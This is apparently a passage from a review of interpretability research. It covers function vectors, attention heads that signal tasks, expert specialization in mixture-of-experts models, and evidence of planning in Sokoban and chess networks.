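A function vector might work just by making words of the right kind more likely. When Todd and colleagues converted the vector for capital cities into scores for words, the top ones were "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To test how much this mattered, they built new vectors that gave the same scores to the top 100 words. For capital cities, the new vector reached 58.1 percent accuracy, compared with 83.2 percent for the original. For opposites, it reached only 4.8 percent, compared with 48.2 percent. Favoring certain words could therefore explain much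 of the effect for capitals but almost none of it for opposites.

Function vectors worked best when inserted in the early and middle layers and had almost no effect in the last ones. A vector that merely favored certain words should still have worked in the last layers, so Todd and colleagues conclude that function vectors trigger a calculation that later layers carry out.

### What a single vector cannot encode

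Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, proposed that a task vector acts like one example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. They derived this for simplified transformers that learn to infer a matrix W from pairs of vectors x and y, where y = Wx. If X and Y hold the example inputs and outputs in their columns and β holds the blending weights, the blended example is the pair Xβ and Yβ. From this one pair, the simplified model estimates W as

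W′ = (Yβ)(Xβ)ᵀ, up to a constant.

W′ maps every vector to a multiple of Yβ, so it cannot represent most two-way mappings. If W′ turns x into y and y into x, then both lie along Yβ, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W′ twice multiplies x by c² and must give x back, so c is 1 or −1. The only two-way mappings W′ can represent are therefore copying and reversing the sign.

To test this in a real model, the researchers mixed tasks with their inverses, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C". The table shows the accuracy of Llama-7B:

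| Pair of tasks | Vector, first direction | Vector, second direction | Vector, mixed | Ten examples, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| Verb and "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |

With letters, the vector still produced the right letter, but not reliably in the right case. The two exceptions were those the theory allows. Copying reached 98 percent, and opposites, which Dong and colleagues treat as a sign reversal, reached 73 percent (83 with examples). "Hot" and "cold" share most of their meaning, so their representations are hardly exact negatives. The proof covers only the simplified models, but the theory correctly predicted which mixtures would fail. Since the model handled mixed letters perfectly when given examples, ordinary in-context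 learning must use more information than one such vector holds.

Function vectors and task vectors also did poorly on one grammatical task, finding the scope of a negation, which is the part of the sentence that it affects. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on this task and on finding the negating word, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often." For the negating word, inserting either kind of vector in the best layers restored about 90 percent of the correct answers in GPT-J and 80 percent in Qwen3-4B. For the scope, it restored between 0 and 50 percent, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the answer format. Answer length may explain part of this gap, since most formats required several words, which may be harder to trigger with one vector. It is unlikely to explain all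 of it, because the vectors also did worse when the model only had to give the last word of the scope.

Training an extracted vector can sometimes make a model much more accurate. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for relations such as "above" and "left of" from two models that process images and text. The models had to name the object that stood in a given relation to another. On pictures of unfamiliar objects, Qwen3-VL answered correctly 21.3 percent of the time with examples and 23.3 percent with the extracted vector. The researchers then trained the vector on 1,000 other pictures, keeping the model's weights frozen, and accuracy rose to 72.2 percent.

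The frozen model could evidently use a clear signal for the relation, but it did not produce one that clear from examples. Like a trained weight mask, a trained vector shows what someone can get a network to do, which the network may never do on its own. Fu and colleagues also combined the vectors for the four basic directions to represent diagonal ones, such as "above left", taking the proportions from a single example. This gave 45.1 percent accuracy in Qwen3-VL, compared with 28.7 percent for four examples.

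### Which heads carry the signal

The heads that produce function vectors mostly attend to the answers in the examples, so they look like induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the top 2 percent of heads by function-vector score with the top 2 percent by induction score in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5 to 15 percent in the other five. Still, the two scores were correlated, and a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

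This correlation had confounded earlier ablation studies. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads impaired learning from examples about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads still impaired it seriously. Induction heads mattered more for the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

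In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads and gradually lost that behavior, while no function-vector head turned into an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

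These experiments also tested whether the same heads serve many tasks. Todd and colleagues had averaged each head's effect over tasks, which favors heads with broad effects and overlooks those that matter for only one task. Yin and Steinhardt chose their heads on 26 tasks and measured the damage on 19 others, so at least some of these heads must be useful beyond the tasks used to select them. Related tasks can share most of their heads. According to *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026), six to eight of the top ten heads, depending on the model, were the same for translating from English into several languages. Disabling the translation heads changed scores on unrelated benchmarks by at most one or two points.

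The method used to select heads matters as much here as it does for circuits. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads whose output on a task differs from what their average behavior predicts. On the task of naming a country's language, only two of the ten heads it selected were among the ten that causal mediation selects.

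### The same task in a different form

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether function vectors represent a task in much the same way however the prompt presents it. It compared vectors extracted from written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", with vectors extracted from examples. Both kinds of vector worked, but of the 20 most important attention heads for each, only seven were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Four shared heads is ten times what chance would produce among 1,024 heads, but still a Jaccard overlap of only 0.11. Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding one, although in some cases adding the same vector twice helped about as much.

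Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors also depend on the format of the examples. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. The researchers also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation regardless of format, and called the sum of these heads' outputs a *concept vector*. In each of four models, at most four of the top 20 heads for concept vectors were also among the top 20 for function vectors.

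Steering Llama-3.1-70B toward the opposite of "salty" showed the difference between function vectors and concept vectors. The function vector from English examples made "sweet" much more likely, but the one from French examples made the beginnings of French words more likely, and the one from multiple-choice questions did the same for an opening bracket. Concept vectors made "sweet" more likely in all three cases. However, they generally had weaker effects than function vectors when the examples and the prompt shared a format, and they did little in prompts without examples. The models thus contain a fairly abstract representation of the relation, but the representation they mainly use to choose an answer also contains details of the format.

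Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found a signal of the task that carries over between prompts with instructions and prompts with examples. They converted each attention head's output directly into scores for words and looked for heads whose output favored words that name the task, which they call *lexical task heads*. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 25 in layer 16 favors "cities" when the task is to name a capital, whether the prompt says "The capital city of Japan is" or gives examples such as "England: London". On average over 17 tasks, 73 percent of a task's lexical task heads were the same for both kinds of prompt.

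The criterion for these heads is loose, since a head qualifies if, in at least 10 percent of prompts, one of its top ten words is on a list of words that describe the task. With instructions, a head could also qualify by repeating a word from the prompt. But the examples do not contain the word "city", so repetition cannot explain the heads that both kinds of prompt share. As further support, when Yang and colleagues used activation patching to insert the heads' average outputs into prompts that contained only the query, outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects. The heads accounted for between 10 and 90 percent of performance, depending on the task.

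This need not conflict with the small overlap that Davidson and colleagues found. They selected the heads with the largest effects averaged over tasks, whereas Yang and colleagues selected heads separately for each task, based on the words their outputs promote. A model can encode one task in several ways at once, and each method finds some of them.

Related tasks often shared lexical task heads, but unrelated tasks, such as translation and recalling facts, often used different ones. A shared head's output still depended on the task. For example, the same head favored "cities" when the task was to name a capital and "companies" when it was to name a product's maker. Outputs recorded on a related task did not have the same effect as outputs recorded on the correct task.

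### Signaling a task and executing it

These experiments, which are easy to overinterpret, provide evidence about whether a model has a common way to signal which task to do, whether the same attention heads carry that signal for many tasks, and whether the same mechanisms then perform the tasks.

There is good evidence that models use the same kind of signal for many tasks, at least short ones such as finding opposites or capitals. A vector at the last position, in the early or middle layers, can make the later layers perform a task, and this works in many contexts. But the vector for a task depends on how the prompt presents it, so models do not seem to have one fixed code per task. The results on mixed letters and negation also suggest that some tasks need more than one vector.

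There is fairly good evidence that the same heads carry the signal for many tasks when prompts use examples, because heads chosen on some tasks proved important for others. The evidence that heads are shared across different kinds of prompt is weaker. Lexical task heads were shared mostly among related tasks. Fu and colleagues chose heads separately for each visual relation, so their results provide little evidence about whether relations share heads.

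Function vectors provide little evidence about whether the same machinery carries out the different tasks. Todd and colleagues compare them to references to functions in a computer program. A program can pass the names of 40 functions through the same variable even if those functions share no code. Picking one of the 40 takes less than six bits, and the code that carries out the function is elsewhere.

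Inserting a function vector and observing the model's answers does not show whether different tasks share a circuit. One model might have a single routine that looks up any requested property of a word, while another has separate circuits for opposites and capital cities. Inserting the vectors for these two tasks would give the same answers in both models, because the vectors only select what happens next. Likewise, a vector that made a model plan would not show whether the model has one planner or a different one for each kind of problem.

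Some experiments followed the signal into the later layers. Yang and colleagues identified *retrieval heads*, which favor the answer, such as "Tokyo", rather than the name of the task. Strengthening the lexical task heads led more retrieval heads to favor the right answer, which supports the division between signaling a task and executing it. The retrieval heads were also shared between instructions and examples, but those are two ways of asking for the same task.

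Mohapatra and Bassett came closer to comparing tasks, because the edit that made their models read a different fact is a task vector. Attention heads in later layers tended to shift more toward the other fact, measured over all 672 heads in Gemma-2-9B and all 1,600 in Qwen3-14B. But their two tasks are nearly identical. Comparing less similar tasks would require inserting each task's vector, tracing which later components turn it into an answer, and checking whether disabling the shared components harms both tasks but not a third.

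## Expert specialization in mixture-of-experts models

Tracing which components of an ordinary language model carry out a task takes a lot of work. A mixture-of-experts model seems to make this easier because its feed-forward layers consist of many parallel blocks, called *experts*, and a small component called a *router* sends each token to only a few of them. Developers use this design to save computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each layer but uses only eight per token. Anyone running the model can record which experts the router selects and compare the selections across tasks, but researchers disagree about how to interpret these records.

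### One token through four experts

The router multiplies the token's activity, x, by a matrix to get one score per expert. A softmax function converts the scores into positive weights, g, that add up to 1. The layer then runs only the k experts with the largest weights, and its output is

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k selected experts,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i.

Suppose a layer has four experts, selects two, and gives a token the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The weights are then 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so experts 1 and 2 process the token. If expert 1 outputs (1, 0) and expert 2 outputs (0, 2), the layer adds 0.64 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 2) = (0.64, 0.48) to the residual stream. Some models first rescale the selected weights to add up to 1, which would make them 0.73 and 0.27. Each layer has its own router and experts, and the next token may go to different experts.

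Without any correction, a router may send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others nearly untrained. Developers therefore often add a *load-balancing loss*. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, use the standard form

L = n Σ fᵢ Pᵢ, summed over all n experts.

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is that expert's weight before selection, averaged over all tokens. With four experts and one selected per token, even use gives 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. Sending every token to the same expert with a weight of 1 gives 4.

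The load-balancing loss can discourage specialization if training computes it over only a few documents at a time. If those documents all contain code, the loss rewards the router for spreading code over every expert, even if sending it to a few would work better. Computing the loss over a large, varied batch removes much of this conflict, because different kinds of text can then go to different experts while overall use stays even.

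Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain the effect mathematically. They write each token's activity as μ + ξ, where μ is common to all tokens in the batch and ξ is particular to the token. For a simplified load-balancing loss, they prove that a nearly optimal router gives every expert about the same score for μ, so μ does not affect which experts are selected. In a batch of code, μ would include whatever marks the text as code. Load balancing is not the only obstacle, however, because tasks and experts did not match up clearly with or without this loss in the models that *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) examines.

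Some models also have *shared experts*, which process every token without routing. Each mixture-of-experts layer in DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts and 64 ordinary ones, from which it selects six for each token. Shared experts are meant to do the work that all text requires, so that the other experts can specialize. They are active in every task by design, so their activity is not evidence that training favors reuse. Having several shared experts also does not make a model more modular, since always-active experts whose outputs are simply added together are equivalent to one larger feed-forward block, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026). In research on multi-task learning, "shared expert" usually means an expert that several tasks can use.

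### Words, topics or operations

The dispute about specialization began with reports on individual models. *OpenMoE* (2024) found that routing depended mostly on the identity of the token and hardly on its context. *Mixtral of Experts* compared how tokens from different subject areas were distributed among the model's eight experts, and found little specialization by topic. *OLMoE* also compared expert use across kinds of text, as well as across vocabulary, and reported much clearer preferences. According to *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), *DeepSeekMoE* instead measured how much performance suffered when the top experts were excluded. A large drop shows that the remaining experts cannot replace the excluded ones, but it does not show what the excluded experts specialize in.

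Some of the disagreement may come from how developers trained the models. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that Mixtral's experts are alike because its developers started them from an ordinary trained model, and that OpenMoE had too little training. They gave a newer model, gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a programming context. The first layer selected mostly the same experts in both contexts, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

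They also argue against expecting routing to follow human categories, because the router only multiplies a token's activity by a matrix, so tokens with similar activity must go to similar experts, whatever makes them similar. In one test, they used solutions by 60 reasoning models to 30 competition mathematics problems. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60 percent of their activated experts, no more than one model's solutions to different problems did. How a solution was written seems to have affected routing about as much as the mathematics did.

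In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) propose that experts specialize in operations, which are narrower than topics but broader than reactions to single words. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. An expert in another model, ERNIE, is active at "and" in "boots and the like" and promotes the words "like" and "alike". Completing such phrases could be useful in any kind of text, so this expert is a plausible task-general component, though about as simple as an induction head. They also found a few experts that resemble topic specialists, including one for patents and legal documents.

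To find out what an expert does, the researchers collected the 20 passages in which it changed the residual stream most, measured by the size of gᵢEᵢ(x). A language model then summarized the expert's role in one sentence. Another model used this description to distinguish new passages where the expert was active from those where other experts in the same layer were active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. Because the descriptions are based on the strongest responses, they may leave out what an expert does with ordinary tokens.

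The evidence that these experts influence the output as described is weaker than it looks. For 30 OLMoE experts, Herbst and colleagues generated sentences in which the expert should promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word's score. But OLMoE selects only eight of the 64 experts in each layer for each token, so this shows little more than that the router selected the expert and the expert raised the word's score. On sentences meant for other experts, the router left the expert out 80 percent of the time, which is also unremarkable, since a random expert would be left out about 87 percent of the time. The descriptions do predict when the router selects an expert, but to show that the model needs the expert for the described operation, the researchers would have had to remove it.

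Herbst and colleagues also grouped the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the experts differed most from the average when the clusters were narrow. They take this as evidence that experts specialize in operations rather than topics. However, merging narrow clusters into broad ones can only hide such differences, so narrow clusters would tend to give higher scores even if the experts specialized in topics.

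### Domains inside mixed experts

An expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, and these need not all serve the same purpose. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, gave each neuron an importance score for each kind of text:

I = √(Σ (p a)²) × ‖w‖, summed over all tokens.

Here p is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert for the token (zero if the router did not select that expert), a is the neuron's activation, and ‖w‖ is the length of its vector of output weights. The score measures how much the neuron adds to the residual stream, whether or not this affects the answer.

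The researchers applied it to six models and nine collections of text. Eight collections covered chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as free text and as multiple-choice questions, and the ninth was code. In each layer, they selected the top 6.25 percent of neurons for each collection. Two samples from the same collection shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples from different collections shared 15 to 24 percent. Randomly chosen sets of the same size would share about 6.25 percent. The models thus use partly different neurons for different subjects, as Han and colleagues found in models without experts.

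These neurons are spread unevenly over the experts. For a typical collection in OLMoE, 17 percent of the experts held 72 percent of the neurons selected for that collection and no other. When the model processed text of that kind, 30 percent of the router's selections went to these experts, compared with 17 percent for other text. An expert can therefore be selected more often for medical text and still process a lot of text on other subjects. This helps to reconcile the earlier reports, because researchers comparing routing frequencies would see the difference for medical text, while researchers looking for an expert dedicated to medicine would not find one.

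Subjects also differ in vocabulary, so their neurons might differ only because the words do. To test this, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues recalculated the scores using only tokens that occurred in every sample. The results for OLMoE were:

| Share of top neurons in common | All tokens | Tokens found in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of text | 74.33% | 85.66% |
| Different kinds of text | 23.68% | 48.24% |
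| Difference | 50.65 points | 37.42 points |

The Jaccard overlap between different kinds of text is roughly 0.13 before the words are matched and 0.32 after, so vocabulary explains part of the original separation between subjects. It does not explain all of it, because overlap between different kinds of text stayed below the level within one kind. In OLMoE, 74 percent of the difference between those two levels remained, and in the other five models, between 82 and 91 percent did. The same token appears to activate partly different neurons in a medical text and in a program.

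For OLMoE, this control covers only the eight distinct tokens that occurred in all of its samples, which made up about 11 percent of the text. Because these tokens appear in Chinese prose, code and medical advice, they are probably punctuation marks or something similarly general, so the result may not hold for words with more content. The researchers also did not equalize how often each token occurred. If one subject uses many commas and another many periods, their top neurons could differ for that reason alone.

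When the researchers removed the top 10 percent of neurons for code, all six models scored 0.4 percent or less on two programming tests. Removing a random 10 percent never lowered the score on any test by more than 16 points. But the researchers tested each removal only on tasks from the matching subject, and the removed sets included neurons that the models also use for other subjects. The models clearly need these neurons for code, but they might need them just as much for everything else.

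Stable routing does not guarantee that an expert keeps doing the same thing, because its neurons can still change roles. Between pretraining checkpoints of OLMoE, neuron importance changed considerably in 240 cases where at most 5 percent of the routing load moved between experts. The pattern held on new text in 209 of these cases.

### Removing experts that many subjects use

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that models rely on many of the same experts for very different subjects. They divided MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, into nine subject areas and found the experts with the highest average weights in each. In each of three models, the top experts for a pair of areas had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.87, compared with an expected 0.07 for random sets of eight experts out of 64. A "standing committee" of two to five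 experts received up to 70 percent of the routing weight in a layer. In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found that general experts were active much more often than experts with a preference for one domain.

The overlap measured on exam questions may be inflated, because by default Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way, and the model is about to name an option in each case. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routing on prompts can be misleading. In late layers, gpt-oss-20b used the same experts for an exam question and an article about Wimbledon, but the patterns diverged once it began to answer the question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers hardly affected predictions on prompts but seriously impaired predictions on the answers.

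Wang, Xu and colleagues also blocked the committee in one layer at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Correct answers fell from 39 percent to 12 percent when they blocked it in an early layer, 9 percent in a middle layer and 3 percent in a late one. The model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions, up from 3 percent. It had probably lost the ability to produce a valid answer, as with Ji and colleagues' keystone neurons. The researchers did not block random experts for comparison, so their results don't establish that the committee matters more than other experts or that it carries out reasoning.

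How often an expert is used is a poor guide to its importance. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested four statistics that developers use to decide which experts to delete, such as how often the router selects an expert. At 200 positions per layer, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared how much each removal damaged the next prediction. None of the statistics reliably predicted the damage in any of three models.

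In the early and middle layers of OLMoE that Engmann and colleagues tested, removing seven of the eight active experts had little effect. The average loss rose by less than 0.083, equivalent to the right token's probability falling from 50 to about 46 percent. In the last layer, the loss rose by 0.431, equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 32 percent. They measured only the effect on the next token, so they would have missed damage that builds up over a longer text. This may be one reason why blocking a committee throughout a question did much more harm.

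Removing specialized experts has had mixed results. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) reports that removing one expert associated with a concept, such as religion or clock times, had no reliable selective effect compared with removing a similar expert. But in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), removing one expert while a model completed a sentence about a patient's diagnosis lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6 to 3.9 percent.

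*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) has the best control for specificity. It locates a set of experts for each factual question. Removing a question's own experts often made the model fail on that question, while removing another question's experts did only slightly more harm than removing random ones. The located experts therefore seem to matter for particular facts rather than for answering questions in general. None of these studies removed the experts that two tasks share and then tested both tasks and a third, as the shared adder example would require.

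### Training experts to form separable groups

Standard training does not produce groups of experts that work without the others. When Wang, Bhagia and Min kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, a standard model lost more than 10 percentage points on tests of that subject. They therefore trained a model, EMO, to form such groups. It has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, one of them always active, and uses about a billion parameters for each token.

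They assumed that a document usually stays on one subject. During training, the router averages its weights over all tokens in a document and selects the d experts with the highest averages as that document's pool. It then sends each token in the document only to experts from this pool. Other documents can have different pools. They drew d at random for each document because a model trained with one pool size worked badly with others. They also computed the load-balancing loss over many documents at once, so that it would not push tokens in the same document toward different experts.

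EMO lost only about 1 point when using a quarter of its experts and about 3 points when using an eighth. With all its experts, it was about as good as the standard model on MMLU (42.8 against 42.4 percent) but slightly worse on some other tests, such as school mathematics (12.0 against 13.9 percent). In EMO, tokens with similar routing tended to share a subject, such as health or US politics, whereas in the standard model they shared a grammatical type, such as preposition or definite article.

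Rewarding the router for matching each task to an expert is a more direct way to separate tasks. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* reports that this produced a clear match between tasks and experts at similar accuracy. Good performance therefore does not require the weak correspondence found in ordinary models.

Experts can form separable groups without containing parts that are reused across tasks. Each of EMO's pools has to contain nearly everything its documents need, apart from what the always-active expert and the attention layers provide. If physics and finance both need addition, training could put an adder in each pool, as it did in the double-addition networks, which had a separate adder for each pair of numbers. It could also put one adder in an expert that belongs to both pools. The tests with reduced sets of experts cannot distinguish these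 cases, because in either case the model could still do physics without the experts that only finance uses.

### What routing leaves out

Routing records show which experts processed a token, but developers set the boundaries between experts by fixing their number and size before training. The router must also select the same number of experts for every token, regardless of how many would be useful. An operation may be spread over several experts or share an expert with other operations. An expert is therefore not necessarily a module, just as an MLP block in an ordinary transformer is not.

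Two tasks that use the same expert may use different neurons in it, as Zhou, Zheng and colleagues' results suggest. Different experts may also contain copies of the same function. An experimenter could look for copies by sending one task's tokens to the other task's expert and checking whether the answers stay correct. If they do, the experts are interchangeable for that purpose, though the model still uses a separate part for each task. To show reuse within one expert, the experimenter could transfer its neurons' activity from one task to the other, as with the prices and suitcase weights.

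In these models the router chooses only among feed-forward blocks, and every token passes through the same attention layers. Two tasks that share no experts can still use the same attention heads to copy a name or to signal which task to do. Separate experts are therefore weak evidence against a task-general component elsewhere in the network.

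## Internal search and whether tasks share it

The shared parts that researchers have found in trained networks do simple jobs, such as copying a word, storing a direction or signaling a task. Wentworth predicted a general planner, which would have to search using the same parts in different tasks. Most experiments have tested only whether a network plans or searches in one kind of task.

### Plans and searches

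A network can have a plan without having searched for it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a *plan* as a sequence of future actions. A network *causally represents* a plan if a simple model, such as a linear probe, can read the plan from the network's activity, and if editing that activity to make the probe read a different plan also changes what the network does. To perform *search*, the network must also compare several full or partial plans and select the one with the highest predicted value.

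A commuter who knows only one route to work has a plan in this sense. They can list every turn in advance, and would drive differently if they had a different route in mind, but they have not compared any routes.

Suppose that a language model can plan both train journeys and chess attacks. Showing that it uses one search process for both would take four findings:

1. While the model plans a journey, some component generates or compares candidates. For example, its activity might represent two routes and their expected arrival times.
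2. This activity causes the choice. If an experimenter swaps the two arrival times, the model should pick the slower route.
3. The same component does the same job with different content when the model plans an attack.
4. Disabling the component harms both kinds of planning but spares tasks that need no planning, such as recalling capital cities.

An attention head that only carries a finished plan to the output could pass the last three tests, so the first test is essential. The last test rules out parts that every task needs, like the keystone neurons whose removal reduced accuracy to zero on every task. The comparison tasks should also be about as difficult as the planning tasks, because any damage to the network tends to lower performance more on hard tasks.

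### Competing routes in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies examine a recurrent network that applies its three layers three times before every move. It learned the game from rewards alone, without a separate model of the rules. Making it wait six steps before its first move raises its success rate by 4.7 percent, so it seems to compute something useful in that time.

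Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for every square, how the player would next enter it and which way the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions form a plan for the level. The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They edited the network's activity so that the probes would predict that the short route was unused and that the first step of the long route was planned. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table shows success rates in percent for these edits and, for comparison, for edits of similar size in random directions.

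| Layer edited | Player's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random edits worked fairly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance of the short route leaves only the long one. The third layer gives the clearest result.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested a similar network on harder, standard levels, using a more precise edit:

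h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the network's activity at a square, p holds the probe's weights for one direction, and α is the score the probe should give that direction. The formula makes the smallest change to h that raises the score to α. If p is (2, 0) and h is (3, 5), the score is 6, and raising it to 10 changes h to (5, 5).

Their probe for box movements predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. Editing the activity changed the direction of a push as intended in 49.3 percent of cases. Many failures were edits that would have trapped a box. The success rate rose to 82.5 percent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and required only one to work without an obvious trap. Edits to the player's path worked only 7.1 percent of the time, so the plan seems to consist mainly of box movements.

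These results show that the network forms a plan, but the evidence that it searches is mixed. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the network first plans an obvious but blocked route and then replaces it with a longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none. They also did not find two plans represented at the same time. Extra thinking time did not help the most on the levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine the most positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly.

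*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the weights, found that routes do compete. It examined the network's 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board, and identified 59 as *path channels*, which store planned movements. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel for boxes means that the network will push a box right from there. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still lowered it by 41.3 percent.

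The network builds its plan from short path segments that start next to boxes and targets. One set of weights extends the segments square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along a segment, erasing paths that lead to a dead end. When two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

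To test this last step, the researchers built a level in which a box could reach its target by two equally good routes. The network at first represented both routes with similar strength, but within two steps only one remained. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions' channels, both routes stayed active. The network thus generates at least two candidates and uses these connections to choose between them. The researchers found the same mechanism in four other training runs.

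Whether this counts as search depends on what counts as evaluation. The activity along a path reflects whether the path is blocked but not how long it is, even though every step reduces the network's reward. The network usually takes the shorter route because it is the first to connect a box to a target, and the researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. Choosing the path that finishes growing first is a crude way to evaluate paths, but it tends to pick good ones.

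However, the network's search and its model of the game are largely the same weights, so the mechanism is not the separate planner that Wentworth described. For example, the weights that extend a path to the right also encode the rule that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. The network can handle new goals within Sokoban, since the targets can be anywhere. After the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a level on a 40 × 40 grid, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 grids. To plan something outside Sokoban, such as a train journey, it would need different weights as well as a different goal.

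### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token and, in a single pass, assigns a probability to every legal move.

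The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker network does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, then gives checkmate with a rook. If the network looks ahead, the square where the rook will land on the third move should affect its choice of first move. To test this, they replaced the network's activity at one square with activity from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, doing this at the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves, the most sensitive square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55.

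One attention head in Leela, the twelfth in layer 12, often carries information from the third move's destination square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the single attention weight between those squares to zero had an effect at least as large as cutting the probability of the correct move from 50 to 18 percent. A probe also predicted the best third move from the network's activity with 92 percent accuracy. This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead along one line of play, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines.

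Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed this up with 609 puzzles in which Leela gave about equal probability to two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. A search that compared both lines would produce this result, but so would a network that scored each line separately, because move probabilities add up to 1 and lowering one raises the others. Scoring lines separately and then choosing the best could still be search if the scores reflect predicted outcomes. Cruz could not determine whether they do or whether the network recognizes familiar patterns.

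Cruz also found weak evidence of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified responded to the same arrangement of moves whether it began at the first move or later in the line, so the network reuses one look-ahead component within chess. But this head was more important when checkmate was near, and another head in the same layer was more important when it was not.

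Leela sometimes computes a correct line of play internally but outputs a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activity after each of Leela's layers into move probabilities and found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. The network still showed the usual signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. In 87.3 percent of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers steered the network away from its late layers' bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles.

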